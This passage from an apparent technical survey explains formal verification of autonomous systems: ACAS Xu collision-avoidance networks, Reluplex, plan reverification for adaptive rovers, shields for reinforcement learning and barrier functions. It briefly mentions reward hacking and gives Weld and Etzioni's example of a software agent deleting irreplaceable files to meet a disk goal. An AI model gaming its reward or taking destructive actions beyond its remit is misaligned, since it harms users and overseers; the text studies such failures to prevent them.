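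Run 13 did not enforce the safe regions during flight. Jeannin and colleagues were discussing three ways to use them: penalise unsafe advisories when calculating the table, adjust the scores in flight, or check each final advisory and replace it if it fails. The third would work like the ground robot's ModelPlex monitor and give the clearest guarantee, but it would add another decision-making component to the aircraft.

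### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The table for unmanned aircraft was so large that researchers proposed compressing it by a factor of about 1,000, using neural networks trained to reproduce its scores. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are at the same height (nine possibilities). Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no advisory.

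Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers call this last operation a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each network contains about 13,300 weights and constants, and all 45 together contain about 600,000.

A network only approximates the table, so its advice may differ from the table's even where the table's advice is safe. The network's inputs can take any value within their ranges, so engineers can't check them one by one as they could the table's entries. They need a way to prove properties of the network's advice for every input in a region at once.

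### Bounding a network's output

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early method in 2009 for checking that a neural network's outputs stay within permitted limits. The method replaces exact inputs with intervals and calculates an interval that must contain the output. If that interval is within the limits, so is every output the network can produce. Tacchella explains the method in *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

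A network with two neurons shows how this works. Its input x runs from −1, for an intruder on the far left, to 1, for one on the far right. Its output y is the strength of the turn, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5:

- The first neuron gives n₁ = max(0, x).
- The second gives n₂ = max(0, −x).
- The output is y = n₁ + n₂.

For x between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1. Adding these intervals gives a y between 0 and 2, so the proof fails, even though no actual input produces a y above 1. The interval calculation doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can't both output 1, because one does so only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1. Tacchella calls such a false alarm a spurious counterexample.

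The remedy is to refine the intervals by splitting the range of x at 0. For x between −1 and 0, n₁ is 0 and n₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, n₂ is 0 and n₁ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. Both halves satisfy the requirement, which completes the proof.

Pulina and Tacchella worked on networks with one hidden layer whose neurons use smooth curves instead of ReLUs. Exact logical reasoning about those curves is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every such question. Refinement does not remove this problem and could continue forever, but Tacchella reports that it often finishes after a reasonable number of rounds. When the method finds a real violation, engineers can use the counterexamples to retrain the network. This could make the network fit those cases too closely, although Tacchella and Pulina did not see this in their experiments.

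ReLU networks allow an exact answer. Each neuron is either on, passing its total through, or off, giving zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, and checking it is routine. The two-neuron example has four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x ≥ 0 | y = x, at most 1 |
| Off | On | x ≤ 0 | y = −x, at most 1 |
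| On | On | x = 0 | y = 0 |
| Off | Off | x = 0 | y = 0 |

An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids trying them all. It adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, and starts without deciding which neurons are on. It then corrects values that violate the ReLU rule and splits a neuron into separate on and off cases only when repeated corrections fail.

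Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. One was that the network never recommends "no advisory" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in about eight hours in total. Checking another property on a single network took about 50 hours, and some checks ran out of time.

Newer tools handle much larger networks. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, added an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. However, the tools check only narrow properties of this classifier, such as whether small changes to a few pixels in one given picture can change the label. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how large a range of situations a tool can cover.

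### Why a correct turn may not prevent a collision

The property that Reluplex proved for 42 networks concerns one decision at a time and requires it to be a turn. A network could satisfy it by ordering a left turn, then a right turn a second later, and so on until the aircraft collided. Whether the turns prevent a collision depends on how the aircraft moves and what the network orders next, so engineers have to analyse the network and the aircraft together, which they call closed-loop verification.

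Bak and Tran did this for the 45 prototype networks. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft responds to advice at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They also rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the network, so that only finitely many inputs were possible.

Their method works backwards from near collisions:

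1. Divide all the possible near collisions into small groups. The first attempt had 1,267,200.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last command.
3. Run the network on the grid points there, and discard those at which it would have given a different command.
4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

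If the search runs out of earlier positions for every group, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches the ten-mile limit, it has found a path from a harmless start to a near collision. Bak and Tran then replay that path without rounding to see whether the original networks also fail.

The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one example, the network orders a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the equipped aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might solve this. In another, the equipped aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back. In a third, the order changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but opposite extremes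 of the network's input, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the failure.

Random simulation could easily miss such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height, but only 0.07 per batch, or about one in every 14 batches, when the aircraft started at different heights. In the equal-height simulations, no near collision involved an equipped aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second.

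Developers often judge these systems by how much they reduce the total number of near collisions in simulation. A system can reduce the total and still cause near collisions that would not otherwise have happened, like the one in which the network turned the aircraft back into danger.

Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when the equipped aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. These speeds are close to the speed of sound, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It checks for near collisions only once a second and does not cover the original networks without rounding. It also assumes perfect sensors and instant compliance with the advice, so the system might still fail in a real aircraft. This makes the proof weaker evidence than the failures, which show a definite fault even under those favourable assumptions.

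Rounding a network's inputs could be useful in a finished system, though it would make the advice slightly worse. The network would then behave like a large table, and engineers could check it, whatever its size or internal design, by running it on every possible input. The check works only if there are few enough possible inputs to run them all, which rules out networks that work from camera images.

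### Checking a network against the safe regions

Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer (2024) found a way to use bounds on a network to prove that aircraft stay apart. They start from a proof, in the same differential dynamic logic used for the ground robot, that any controller is safe if its decisions stay within certain limits. The safe regions for ACAS X are limits of this kind. Proving that the network's decisions always stay within them then proves that the network is safe for an encounter of any length.

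This divides the work as the contracts did for the unmanned aircraft. The theorem prover deals with motion without examining the network, and the network verifier checks single decisions without simulating a flight. The safe regions have curved boundaries, but most network verifiers accept only straight ones. The researchers' tool therefore breaks each problem into pieces that an ordinary verifier can handle, and checks possible counterexamples exactly.

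They applied it to research networks that give vertical advice. They proved the networks safe in some scenarios, with no time limit. In others, the tool mapped all the regions where the networks' advice was unsafe. These results, like those of Jeannin and colleagues, depend on the model's assumptions about the pilot and the intruder.

### Prototypes and standards

The unsafe networks were an early research prototype. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published standards for ACAS Xa in 2018 and ACAS Xu in 2020. Both systems use tables, so the collisions Bak and Tran found are evidence about the compressed prototype, not about either standardised system.

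Runs 12 and 13 were also development versions, so the rates of disagreement do not apply to the tables in the standards. The safe regions do not depend on any particular table, and engineers can compare them with each new version without repeating the proof.

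## Planetary rovers that rewrite their own plans

Engineers produced each new version of the ACAS X table and could check it before any aircraft used it. A robot on another planet may have to change its own behaviour, because parts can break where nobody can repair them and instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive. A system whose behaviour changes after design is called an adaptive system, and a proof about its original behaviour does not cover the new behaviour.

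One strategy is to let the machine change and then recheck it before it acts on the change. Researchers studying this strategy took up a challenge that two computer scientists had issued about software assistants.

### A version of Asimov's First Law

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, called on researchers to find a practical way to make real agents obey a similar rule. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring a disk below 90% full, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

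A program cannot test whether an action is "harmful" until somebody defines the word. Weld and Etzioni replaced it with two kinds of condition that a user can write in logic:

- `dont-disturb(C)` means that if C is true at the start, no action may make it false. This overrides the user's orders.
- `restore(C)` means that if C is true at the start, it must be true again when the agent finishes. The user's orders override this.

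A `dont-disturb` condition C is a prohibition. If C is true in W₀, the state of the world before the plan starts, it must also be true in every Wⱼ, the state after action j.

To protect the files, a user could require that every file either exists or is on tape. The agent's planner, which assembles a list of actions to reach a goal, compares each effect of an action with each condition before adding the action to the list. Deleting `paper.tex` breaks the condition unless the file is on tape. When the planner finds a conflict like this, it has four options:

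- **Disavow:** accept the action because its effect was already true at the start.
- **Confront:** if the effect happens only in certain circumstances, add a step that prevents those circumstances.
- **Evade:** add a step that keeps the condition true despite the effect, such as copying the file to tape.
- **Refuse:** look for another way to reach the goal.

The planner cannot disavow the deletion, because the file exists, and it cannot confront the deletion, because deleting a file always removes it. It must either copy the file to tape or not delete it.

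Weld and Etzioni also considered giving every outcome a score, but the planner might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. Their test needs only a short calculation for each new action.

The conditions forbid only new damage. If a private file is already readable by everyone, the agent does not have to fix it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every `dont-disturb` condition, so the conditions can never contradict each other. But they leave out the part of Asimov's law about inaction, for which Weld and Etzioni offer only a partial extension. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has exactly the predicted effect. These assumptions may be tolerable for files on one person's computer, but they rarely hold for a robot.

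### Two rovers and a lander

Weld and Etzioni's planner checks a plan while building it. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory took up their challenge for machines that revise a plan already in use. Her main example resembles the Mars Pathfinder mission with an extra rover. A far rover collects samples and data and passes them to an intermediate rover, which delivers them to a lander. The lander transmits data to Earth.

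Each machine has a finite-state plan, which is a diagram of states and arrows like a simple statechart:

| Machine | State | Actions it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Far rover | Collecting | Collect or deliver |
| Far rover | Delivering | Deliver |
| Intermediate rover | Receiving | Receive |
| Intermediate rover | Delivering | Deliver |
| Lander | Transmitting | Transmit or pause |
| Lander | Pausing | Pause |
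| Lander | Receiving | Receive |

At each time step, every machine takes an action that its state allows, observes what the others did, and follows the matching arrow to its next state. Like the ground robot's model, the plans don't specify which allowed action a machine will take.

The intermediate rover must never deliver data to the lander while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would then be receiving new data while sending old data. In the notation used for the software pilot, this is □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit), where I is the intermediate rover and L is the lander.

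Checking this requires considering the plans together, so Gordon combines them into their product, which has a state for every combination of the machines' states. In this example, the product has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. An arrow joins two combined states only if all three plans allow that step.

For example, suppose the far rover is collecting, the intermediate rover is receiving and the lander is transmitting. If the far rover delivers, the intermediate rover receives and the lander transmits, the product moves to the state (delivering, delivering, receiving), in which the intermediate rover is ready to deliver and the lander is ready to receive. The model checker explores the whole product and confirms that the prohibition holds.

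Gordon also proves a promise, that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

The original plans can come from engineers or from an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of plans in simulation and keeps the ones that score best. After landing, each machine has one plan and makes one small change to it at a time. For instance, a lander with a damaged transmitter might delete "transmit" from its plan. The machine with the most powerful computer then checks the new product of all the machines' plans. If the check fails, the machines have to try a different change or repair the plan, although Gordon leaves the method of repair to later work.

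### Removing and adding behaviour

Some changes need no new check. Let L(S) be the set of all infinite sequences of actions that a plan S allows. The plan satisfies a property if every sequence in L(S) does. If the machine produces a new plan S′ only by removing possibilities, then

L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

Every remaining sequence was already in the original plan, so the original proof covers it. This applies to plans of any size and any number of machines.

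Deleting an arrow also preserves promises. If the arrow lies between the far rover's delivery and the lander's receipt, deleting it removes every sequence that used it, and the remaining sequences still keep the promise that the lander will receive the delivery. This assumes that the machines always have a next step. A plan that allows no sequences at all satisfies every property, like the lift that never moves, so Gordon notes that the learning software must also check that the plan is still usable.

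Adding possibilities, by contrast, can break the prohibition. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it may also transmit in its receiving state. In the combined state (delivering, delivering, receiving), the intermediate rover has to deliver and the lander may now transmit, which is prohibited. Not every addition is harmful, but the old proof doesn't cover the new sequences.

### Moving an action to another arrow

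Many useful changes move an action from one arrow to another arrow from the same state. For example, an action that used to take the machine to a different state can instead keep it in its current one.

If all the machines share one combined plan, this change cannot break a prohibition on actions. The action was already possible in that state and now leads back to the same state, so no new state or action becomes reachable. But the change can break a promise, because a machine that keeps returning to the same state may never reach the promised action. It could also break a rule about order, such as "never transmit twice in a row". That rule is a safety property, but Gordon's proof covers only prohibitions on what the machines do in a single step.

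The guarantee also fails if each machine has its own plan. In Gordon's counterexample, the lander changes its plan so that it stays in its transmitting state after a transmission instead of moving to receiving. This change adds no states or actions to the lander's plan, but the step described earlier now leads to (delivering, delivering, transmitting), which the product could not reach before. At the next step, the intermediate rover has to deliver and the lander may transmit again.

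Gordon's results for all the changes are:

| Change to the plan | Prohibition, one shared plan | Prohibition, separate plans | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow, restrict the actions on it, or delete an action from a state | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move an action to another existing arrow, or make the machine stay in its state | Safe | Check again | Check again |
| Add an arrow, allow more actions on an existing one, or add an action to a state | Check again | Check again | Check again |
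| Move an action to a new arrow that leads to a different state | Check again | Check again | Check again |

### Checking only what changed

When a change does need a new check, the machine can often avoid repeating the whole proof by using Gordon's incremental reverification methods.

If the lander changes where one action leads from one of its states, only the combined states that include that lander state are affected. The software updates those entries and keeps the rest of the product. Because nothing before the change can be different, it starts its search from the affected states that the machines could already reach. From each one, it first follows only the changed action, then explores whatever comes after it.

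The check can be even shorter when the machines share one plan and the change only allows more actions on an existing arrow. The arrow still leads to the same state, so the software only has to check whether any newly allowed action is forbidden.

A similar shortcut works for promises. If the old actions on the arrow fulfilled the promise, the new ones must also fulfil it, and none of them may create a new obligation. This test never accepts a bad change, but it can reject a good one, because the machine might still fulfil the promise elsewhere in the plan.

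### The half-billion-fold speed-up

Gordon tested these methods on randomly generated plans for three agents, with 25 or 45 states each and 12 possible joint actions. The larger plans have 45³ = 91,125 combined states. She made sure that each set of plans satisfied the property, applied one random change, and timed the full and incremental checks. Each result is an average over 30 runs, six for each of five properties. For the 45-state plans, the times were:

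| Change and property | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change, prohibition, separate plans | 0.40 s | 0.002 s | About 230 times |
| Any change, promise, separate plans | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | About 8 times |
| More actions on an arrow, prohibition, shared plan | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | About 100,000 times |
| More actions on an arrow, promise, shared plan | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | About 480 million times |

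The last row shows the half-billion-fold speed-up that Gordon reports for checking a promise rather than a prohibition. The two checks do different amounts of work. The full check listed every violation, an average of 12,553 per run, and searched further for each one. The shortcut only accepts or rejects the change, and half of its answers were false alarms. Gordon argues that false alarms matter little when a machine can try another change within microseconds, but the machine may still reject some useful changes. Her more general incremental method took 2,424 seconds on the same problems, and its 16% time saving was not statistically significant.

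The shortcut for prohibitions has the advantage of giving no false alarms. But the full check took only a fifth of a second, so the shortcut would mainly help with larger plans or machines that try many changes in quick succession.

### Spears's later view

Gordon later published as Diana Spears. She told Muehlhauser in an interview that she had always found logic-based methods hard to scale to complex real-world problems because of the computation they need. Over her career, she had come to prefer checking systems while they run.

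One reason is state-space explosion. A fourth agent with 45 states would increase the number of combined states from 91,125 to 4.1 million. Incremental methods make later checks faster, but the engineers still have to complete the first proof. In the worst case, the general incremental method takes about as long as a full check.

Spears pointed to research at NASA Ames that followed a talk she gave there in about 2000. That research compares a running system's inputs and outputs with those of a reference model. She also mentioned work by John Rushby at SRI International, which derives a monitor from the argument that a system is safe. She thought the most important topic for further research was how machines can repair themselves.

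Her preference is reasonable for large systems, since a monitor has to examine only the situations that occur. However, a monitor detects a bad plan only when the machine is about to carry it out. Gordon noted in the original paper that software could block a forbidden action during operation, but nobody would then know whether the plan still worked without it. Checking the plan beforehand can show whether it does, if engineers have specified delivery as a promise.

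### Why neural networks are harder to recheck

Gordon's shortcuts depend on knowing exactly what changed and what the change can affect. In a finite-state plan, the machine changes an entry in a table, and software can find the consequences by following the transitions from that entry.

Training a neural network usually adjusts many of its weights at once, and even one weight can affect the output for a wide range of inputs. The two-neuron network in the collision-avoidance case computed max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which had to stay at or below 1.5. If training changes the first term to max(0, 1.6x), the output changes for every positive x and reaches 1.6 at x = 1. An engineer can see this immediately in a two-neuron network, but not in one with 13,300 weights and constants.

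Networks also lack an equivalent of deleting an action. A finite-state plan can allow several actions in the same state, so a machine can remove one and keep the others. A network that gives one output for each input can only replace that output with another, which the old proof may not cover. Engineers can verify the whole network again after each update or put fixed bounds around a policy that keeps changing, as in the next case, where robots learn by trial and error.

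### Continuous assurance

Robots also change when engineers update their software. Engineers would again like to recheck only what the change affects, but their evidence may include tests and simulations as well as proofs. They often organise this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework for keeping this argument up to date throughout a system's life:

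1. During design, engineers verify models of the system and link the results to the claims they support. They also record which assumptions need monitoring and how much work it would take to replace each piece of evidence.
2. During operation, monitors reopen a claim if one of its assumptions fails or if confidence in it falls below a chosen level, such as 0.95.
3. After an update, software classifies the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers then replace the evidence for invalid and uncertain claims, taking into account the cost and the importance of each claim for safety.

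One example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. Above one radiation level it slows down, and above a higher level it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. If an update raised the level at which it stops, engineers would have to recheck the claims about the robot's radiation exposure and its chance of finishing a patrol. They might still be able to keep the proof that it visits the four points in the right order.

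Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage. They check the robot's logic with RoboChart and calculate probabilities with PRISM, another model checker. When the PRISM results change, their software rebuilds the related part of the argument, much as Resolute did for the unmanned aircraft. Engineers still have to link the RoboChart results by hand.

The framework covers many more kinds of change than Gordon's methods, but it gives a weaker guarantee about which checks engineers can skip. Gordon proved that certain changes cannot affect certain properties, whereas the framework's software relies on the recorded links between claims, models and evidence. If a link is missing, a claim could remain marked as valid after an update has made its evidence obsolete.

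### Dynamic certification

Regulators also need a way to deal with systems that change after approval. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose approving a system for particular uses in particular places, then revising the list as evidence accumulates. Testing has three stages:

- **Early-phase testing** uses models and controlled settings, when changing the design is still cheap.
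- **Transitional testing** takes place in realistic conditions under close supervision. Engineers deliberately look for situations in which the system fails.
- **Confirmatory testing** puts the system into use under the conditions on the approved list, with monitoring that regulators can gradually reduce.

If a later stage contradicts the model, engineers return to an earlier one.

Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its radio connection, and so might land on a delivery robot. They model the streets as a grid, with probability p₁ that the drone loses its connection and p₂ that it regains it. Nobody knows these probabilities at first, so the engineers calculate the best flying strategy for a range of values.

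If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the drone delivers its package without landing on the robot at least 93% of the time. If tests show that they differ, the engineers repeat the calculation with separate values and might then approve the drone only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit, but a city with concrete buildings might need more signal towers or a drone with a better radio.

The engineers could also change the rules for the city so that the drone lands only on roofs. In the model, it can then always complete its delivery safely, whatever the values of p₁ and p₂. However, it may have to wait on a roof so long that the engineers need to add its battery to the model.

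The 93% figure measures successful delivery as well as safety, and it comes from a simple grid, so it does not show how safe a real drone would be. The limit on p₁ is more useful because a regulator can measure radio coverage in a neighbourhood before allowing drones there.

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, first for limited uses and then for wider ones as evidence accumulates. They acknowledge that regulators could not apply the same procedures directly to software. One difference is that an adaptive machine, unlike a drug, may change between stages, and the regulator then has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

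## Robots that learn by trial and error

Gordon's rovers checked each new plan before they used it. A robot that learns by trial and error may change its behaviour after every action, and nobody can verify a large neural network that often. Engineers can instead prove a limit once and keep the robot inside it, whatever it learns.

A safety filter enforces the limit. It passes a controller's action if the action is provably safe under a model, and otherwise replaces it. The ground robot's sandbox and the fighter's Simplex switch both work roughly this way. The filter has more to do in a learning robot, because the robot has to try actions before it has any evidence that they are good. The robot also collects data that engineers can use to improve the filter's model.

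### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to earn the largest total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate of this long-run total for every action in every state and corrects the estimates after each step.

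The agent needs no model of its surroundings, so the method is attractive where engineers cannot write a good one. Engineers can set a large penalty for crashing, but the agent learns about the penalty by crashing. A reward also does not guarantee good behaviour after training. One danger listed in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

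### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a filter called a shield to the learning agent. They compute it before learning begins, from the prohibition and a coarse model of the surroundings. The model lists what might happen next in each state, without probabilities. They then set up a game in which the surroundings are the opponent and can always pick the worst outcome on the list. The agent wins if it never violates the prohibition. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the opponent does, and the shield blocks every action that could lead out of it.

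Suppose a robot collects parcels in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. The parcels are in square 1, which is a dead end, and a side bay opens off square 2. A forklift is somewhere to the robot's right. Each turn, the robot moves one square or stays, and then the forklift does the same. The robot must never share a square with the forklift, which is too wide for the bay.

To find the winning region, engineers work backwards from the collisions:

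- With the robot in 1 and the forklift in 2, the robot has lost. If it stays, the forklift hits it, and its only other move is into the forklift.
- With the robot in 1 and the forklift in 3, it has also lost. If it stays, the forklift can move to 2, which is the previous case. If it moves to 2, the forklift can move there too.
- With the robot in 1 and the forklift in 4, it can still escape by moving to 2. Even if the forklift follows to 3, the robot can enter the bay on its next turn.

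In every other position the robot can reach the bay in time, so the search ends with two lost positions. The shield follows from them:

| Robot | Forklift | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Any move | None |
| 2 | 4 | Stay, or enter the bay | Left, right |
| 2 | 3 | Enter the bay | Everything else |
| 1 | 5 | Stay, or move right | None |
| 1 | 4 | Move right | Stay |

The second row shows why the shield has to check more than one move ahead. If the robot moved left with the forklift in 4, the earliest they could collide would be on the forklift's second move, but the robot might already be trapped after the first. A monitor that checked only one move ahead would let the robot move left.

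The safety argument is the same as for the fighter's recoverable set, with the winning region replacing that set. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some world that fits the model, the action would have a real chance of leading to a violation. The shield contains nothing about parcels, so the agent still has to learn when a trip into square 1 is worthwhile.

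In one example, an agent learns to heat a 100-litre water tank cheaply. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The inlet can deliver 2 litres a second, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could bring it past 99.

### Where to put the shield

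The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. The second arrangement also works with a finished policy that engineers cannot alter, but when the shield replaces an action, it is unclear whether to assign the reward to the action the agent proposed or the one the shield carried out.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to learn when a shield replaces its unsafe action. The agent can record a penalty for the action it proposed, or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. With the second method, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, since the shield always corrects them. The penalty does not guarantee that unsafe proposals disappear either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

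Experiments tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The grid and car shields each took at most two seconds to compute. The car learned to drive clockwise around a block. Without a shield, it was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one and learned faster. On the larger grid, where the robot had to avoid a moving opponent, it found the best route only when it could submit three actions in order of preference and received no penalties for actions the shield corrected. The *Seaquest* shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and did not change the agent's score.

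These results show that a shield need not slow learning down, at least in small simulated problems. They provide little evidence about shields with wrong models, because the grid shields used exact ones. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but think it is unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state.

### Justified speculative control

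What should the robot do when its surroundings stop matching the model? Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, propose a method called justified speculative control. It starts from a hybrid-system model with a proof in KeYmaera X, from which ModelPlex, the monitor generator described for the ground robot, derives two checks. One compares the last movement with the model. The other tests whether the proof permits a proposed action. At each step:

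1. If the last movement fits the model, the agent chooses among the actions that the proof permits.
2. If it does not fit, the agent may choose any action at all.
3. The agent observes the result and updates its policy.

The theorem guarantees that the robot never reaches an unsafe state as long as its surroundings behave as the model allows. When they don't, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe, so Fulton and Platzer remove the restriction on the robot's actions. But an inaccurate model may still be more useful than no model. On an unexpectedly wet floor, braking in front of a wall is still sensible, whereas an unrestricted agent that has learned nothing about wet floors could accelerate. A second version therefore rewards the agent for returning to states where the model's predictions hold.

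They tried the method on simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another by braking, accelerating or keeping its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable:

| Simulation | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
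| Fits the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random disturbances | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random disturbances | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

At each step, there was a 5% chance that a disturbance would shift the gap between the cars by two units. When Fulton and Platzer raised the disturbance level to 50%, the original method crashed from 41 starting states, and the version with the extra reward crashed from 34.

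The zero in the first row confirms the theorem, and the five crashes in the third suggest that the method copes with small departures from the model. The other columns are less impressive. Fulton and Platzer's figures show more cases of falling behind with their method, although they write that it produced fewer. The monitored car lost the car ahead from 96% of starting states. Among the runs that did not crash, the car followed steadily in about 4% with monitors and 2 to 3% without. The monitors turned crashes into safe failures but did not teach the car to follow, the same problem as with a lift that is safe only because it never moves.

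Platzer points out another way monitors can help with learning. After a crash, an agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused it, whereas a monitor identifies the unsafe action as soon as the agent proposes it.

### Carrying several models

Engineers sometimes don't know which model is right but can list the plausible ones. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) give the robot all of these models, with a proof and monitors for each. The robot discards any model that an observation contradicts, and it may take an action only if every remaining model permits it.

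For example, at 1 m/s the ground robot needed 0.71 m of clearance on a dry floor, where it could brake at 1 m/s², and 1.32 m on a wet floor, where it could brake at only 0.5 m/s². A robot with a model of each floor starts with the 1.32 m margin. While still far from any obstacle, it brakes for a tenth of a second. The dry model predicts that it will slow by 0.1 m/s, and the wet model predicts 0.05 m/s. If it slows by 0.1 m/s, it discards the wet model and reduces its margin to 0.71 m.

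Fulton and Platzer prove that the robot stays safe if one model on the list is accurate. No observation can contradict an accurate model, so its restrictions remain in force. In a more active version of the method, the robot prefers safe actions for which the models predict different results, like the short test of the brakes. If such an action is available in every state for each wrong model, the robot eventually discards all of them.

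Writing a separate proof for each model would be slow, so researchers built tools that alter a model and its proof together. One tool adds a bounded disturbance to the equations of motion. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and changes the controller to keep the robot clear of the whole circle.

The method was tested on cruise control with an unknown factor that made the cars' relative acceleration stronger or weaker than commanded. The car never crashed in 1,000 training episodes, while justified speculative control crashed 204 times and earned less reward. The test favoured the method because the true factor was among the candidates and stayed the same throughout each episode.

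A robot that tests its brakes on a dry floor and then drives onto a wet one breaks the theorem's assumption, because neither the dry-floor model nor the wet-floor model describes the whole trip. Fulton and Platzer also tried a version that restores the full list of candidate models at the start of each new task, such as when a car leaves a junction and approaches a pedestrian crossing. That works if the floor changes only between tasks. There must also be at least one action that every candidate permits. If one model requires the robot to brake and another requires it to accelerate, there is no such action.

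### Limiting continuous motion

A shield's table suits squares and turns, but a real robot's position and speed change continuously. Control barrier functions provide a filter for this case. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and then require

h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to danger, the more slowly it may approach.

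For a robot facing a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres. The condition then limits the speed of approach to αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 2 m away, and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. If it starts 2 m away and always moves as fast as the condition allows, its distance after t seconds is 2e^(−0.5t) m, which shrinks without ever reaching zero.

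The filter changes the agent's command as little as possible. At 2 m from the wall, a command to approach at 0.6 m/s passes unchanged, while one to approach at 1.5 m/s becomes 1 m/s. Commands to move sideways or away from the wall also pass. When several limits apply, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the original. For many robots, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. The safety system for the simulated X-62A used such functions.

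This example assumes the robot can change its speed instantly. If the robot needs time to brake, h has to include the braking distance, as the ground robot's invariant did. Finding a suitable h for a complicated machine can be the hardest part.

Suppose something may also push the robot towards the wall, such as wind or a sloping floor, at up to D metres per second. The robot's own speed of approach must then be at most αh − D:

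| Largest push allowed for | Speed limit at 2 m | Closest the robot may approach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 m/s | Any distance above zero |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 0.2 m |

If engineers know only that the push is at most 0.5 m/s, the robot can never collect anything within a metre of the wall. If the robot learns from measurements that the push is at most 0.1 m/s, it can go 0.8 m closer to the wall and move almost twice as fast when it is 2 m away.

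### A quadrotor that starts by falling

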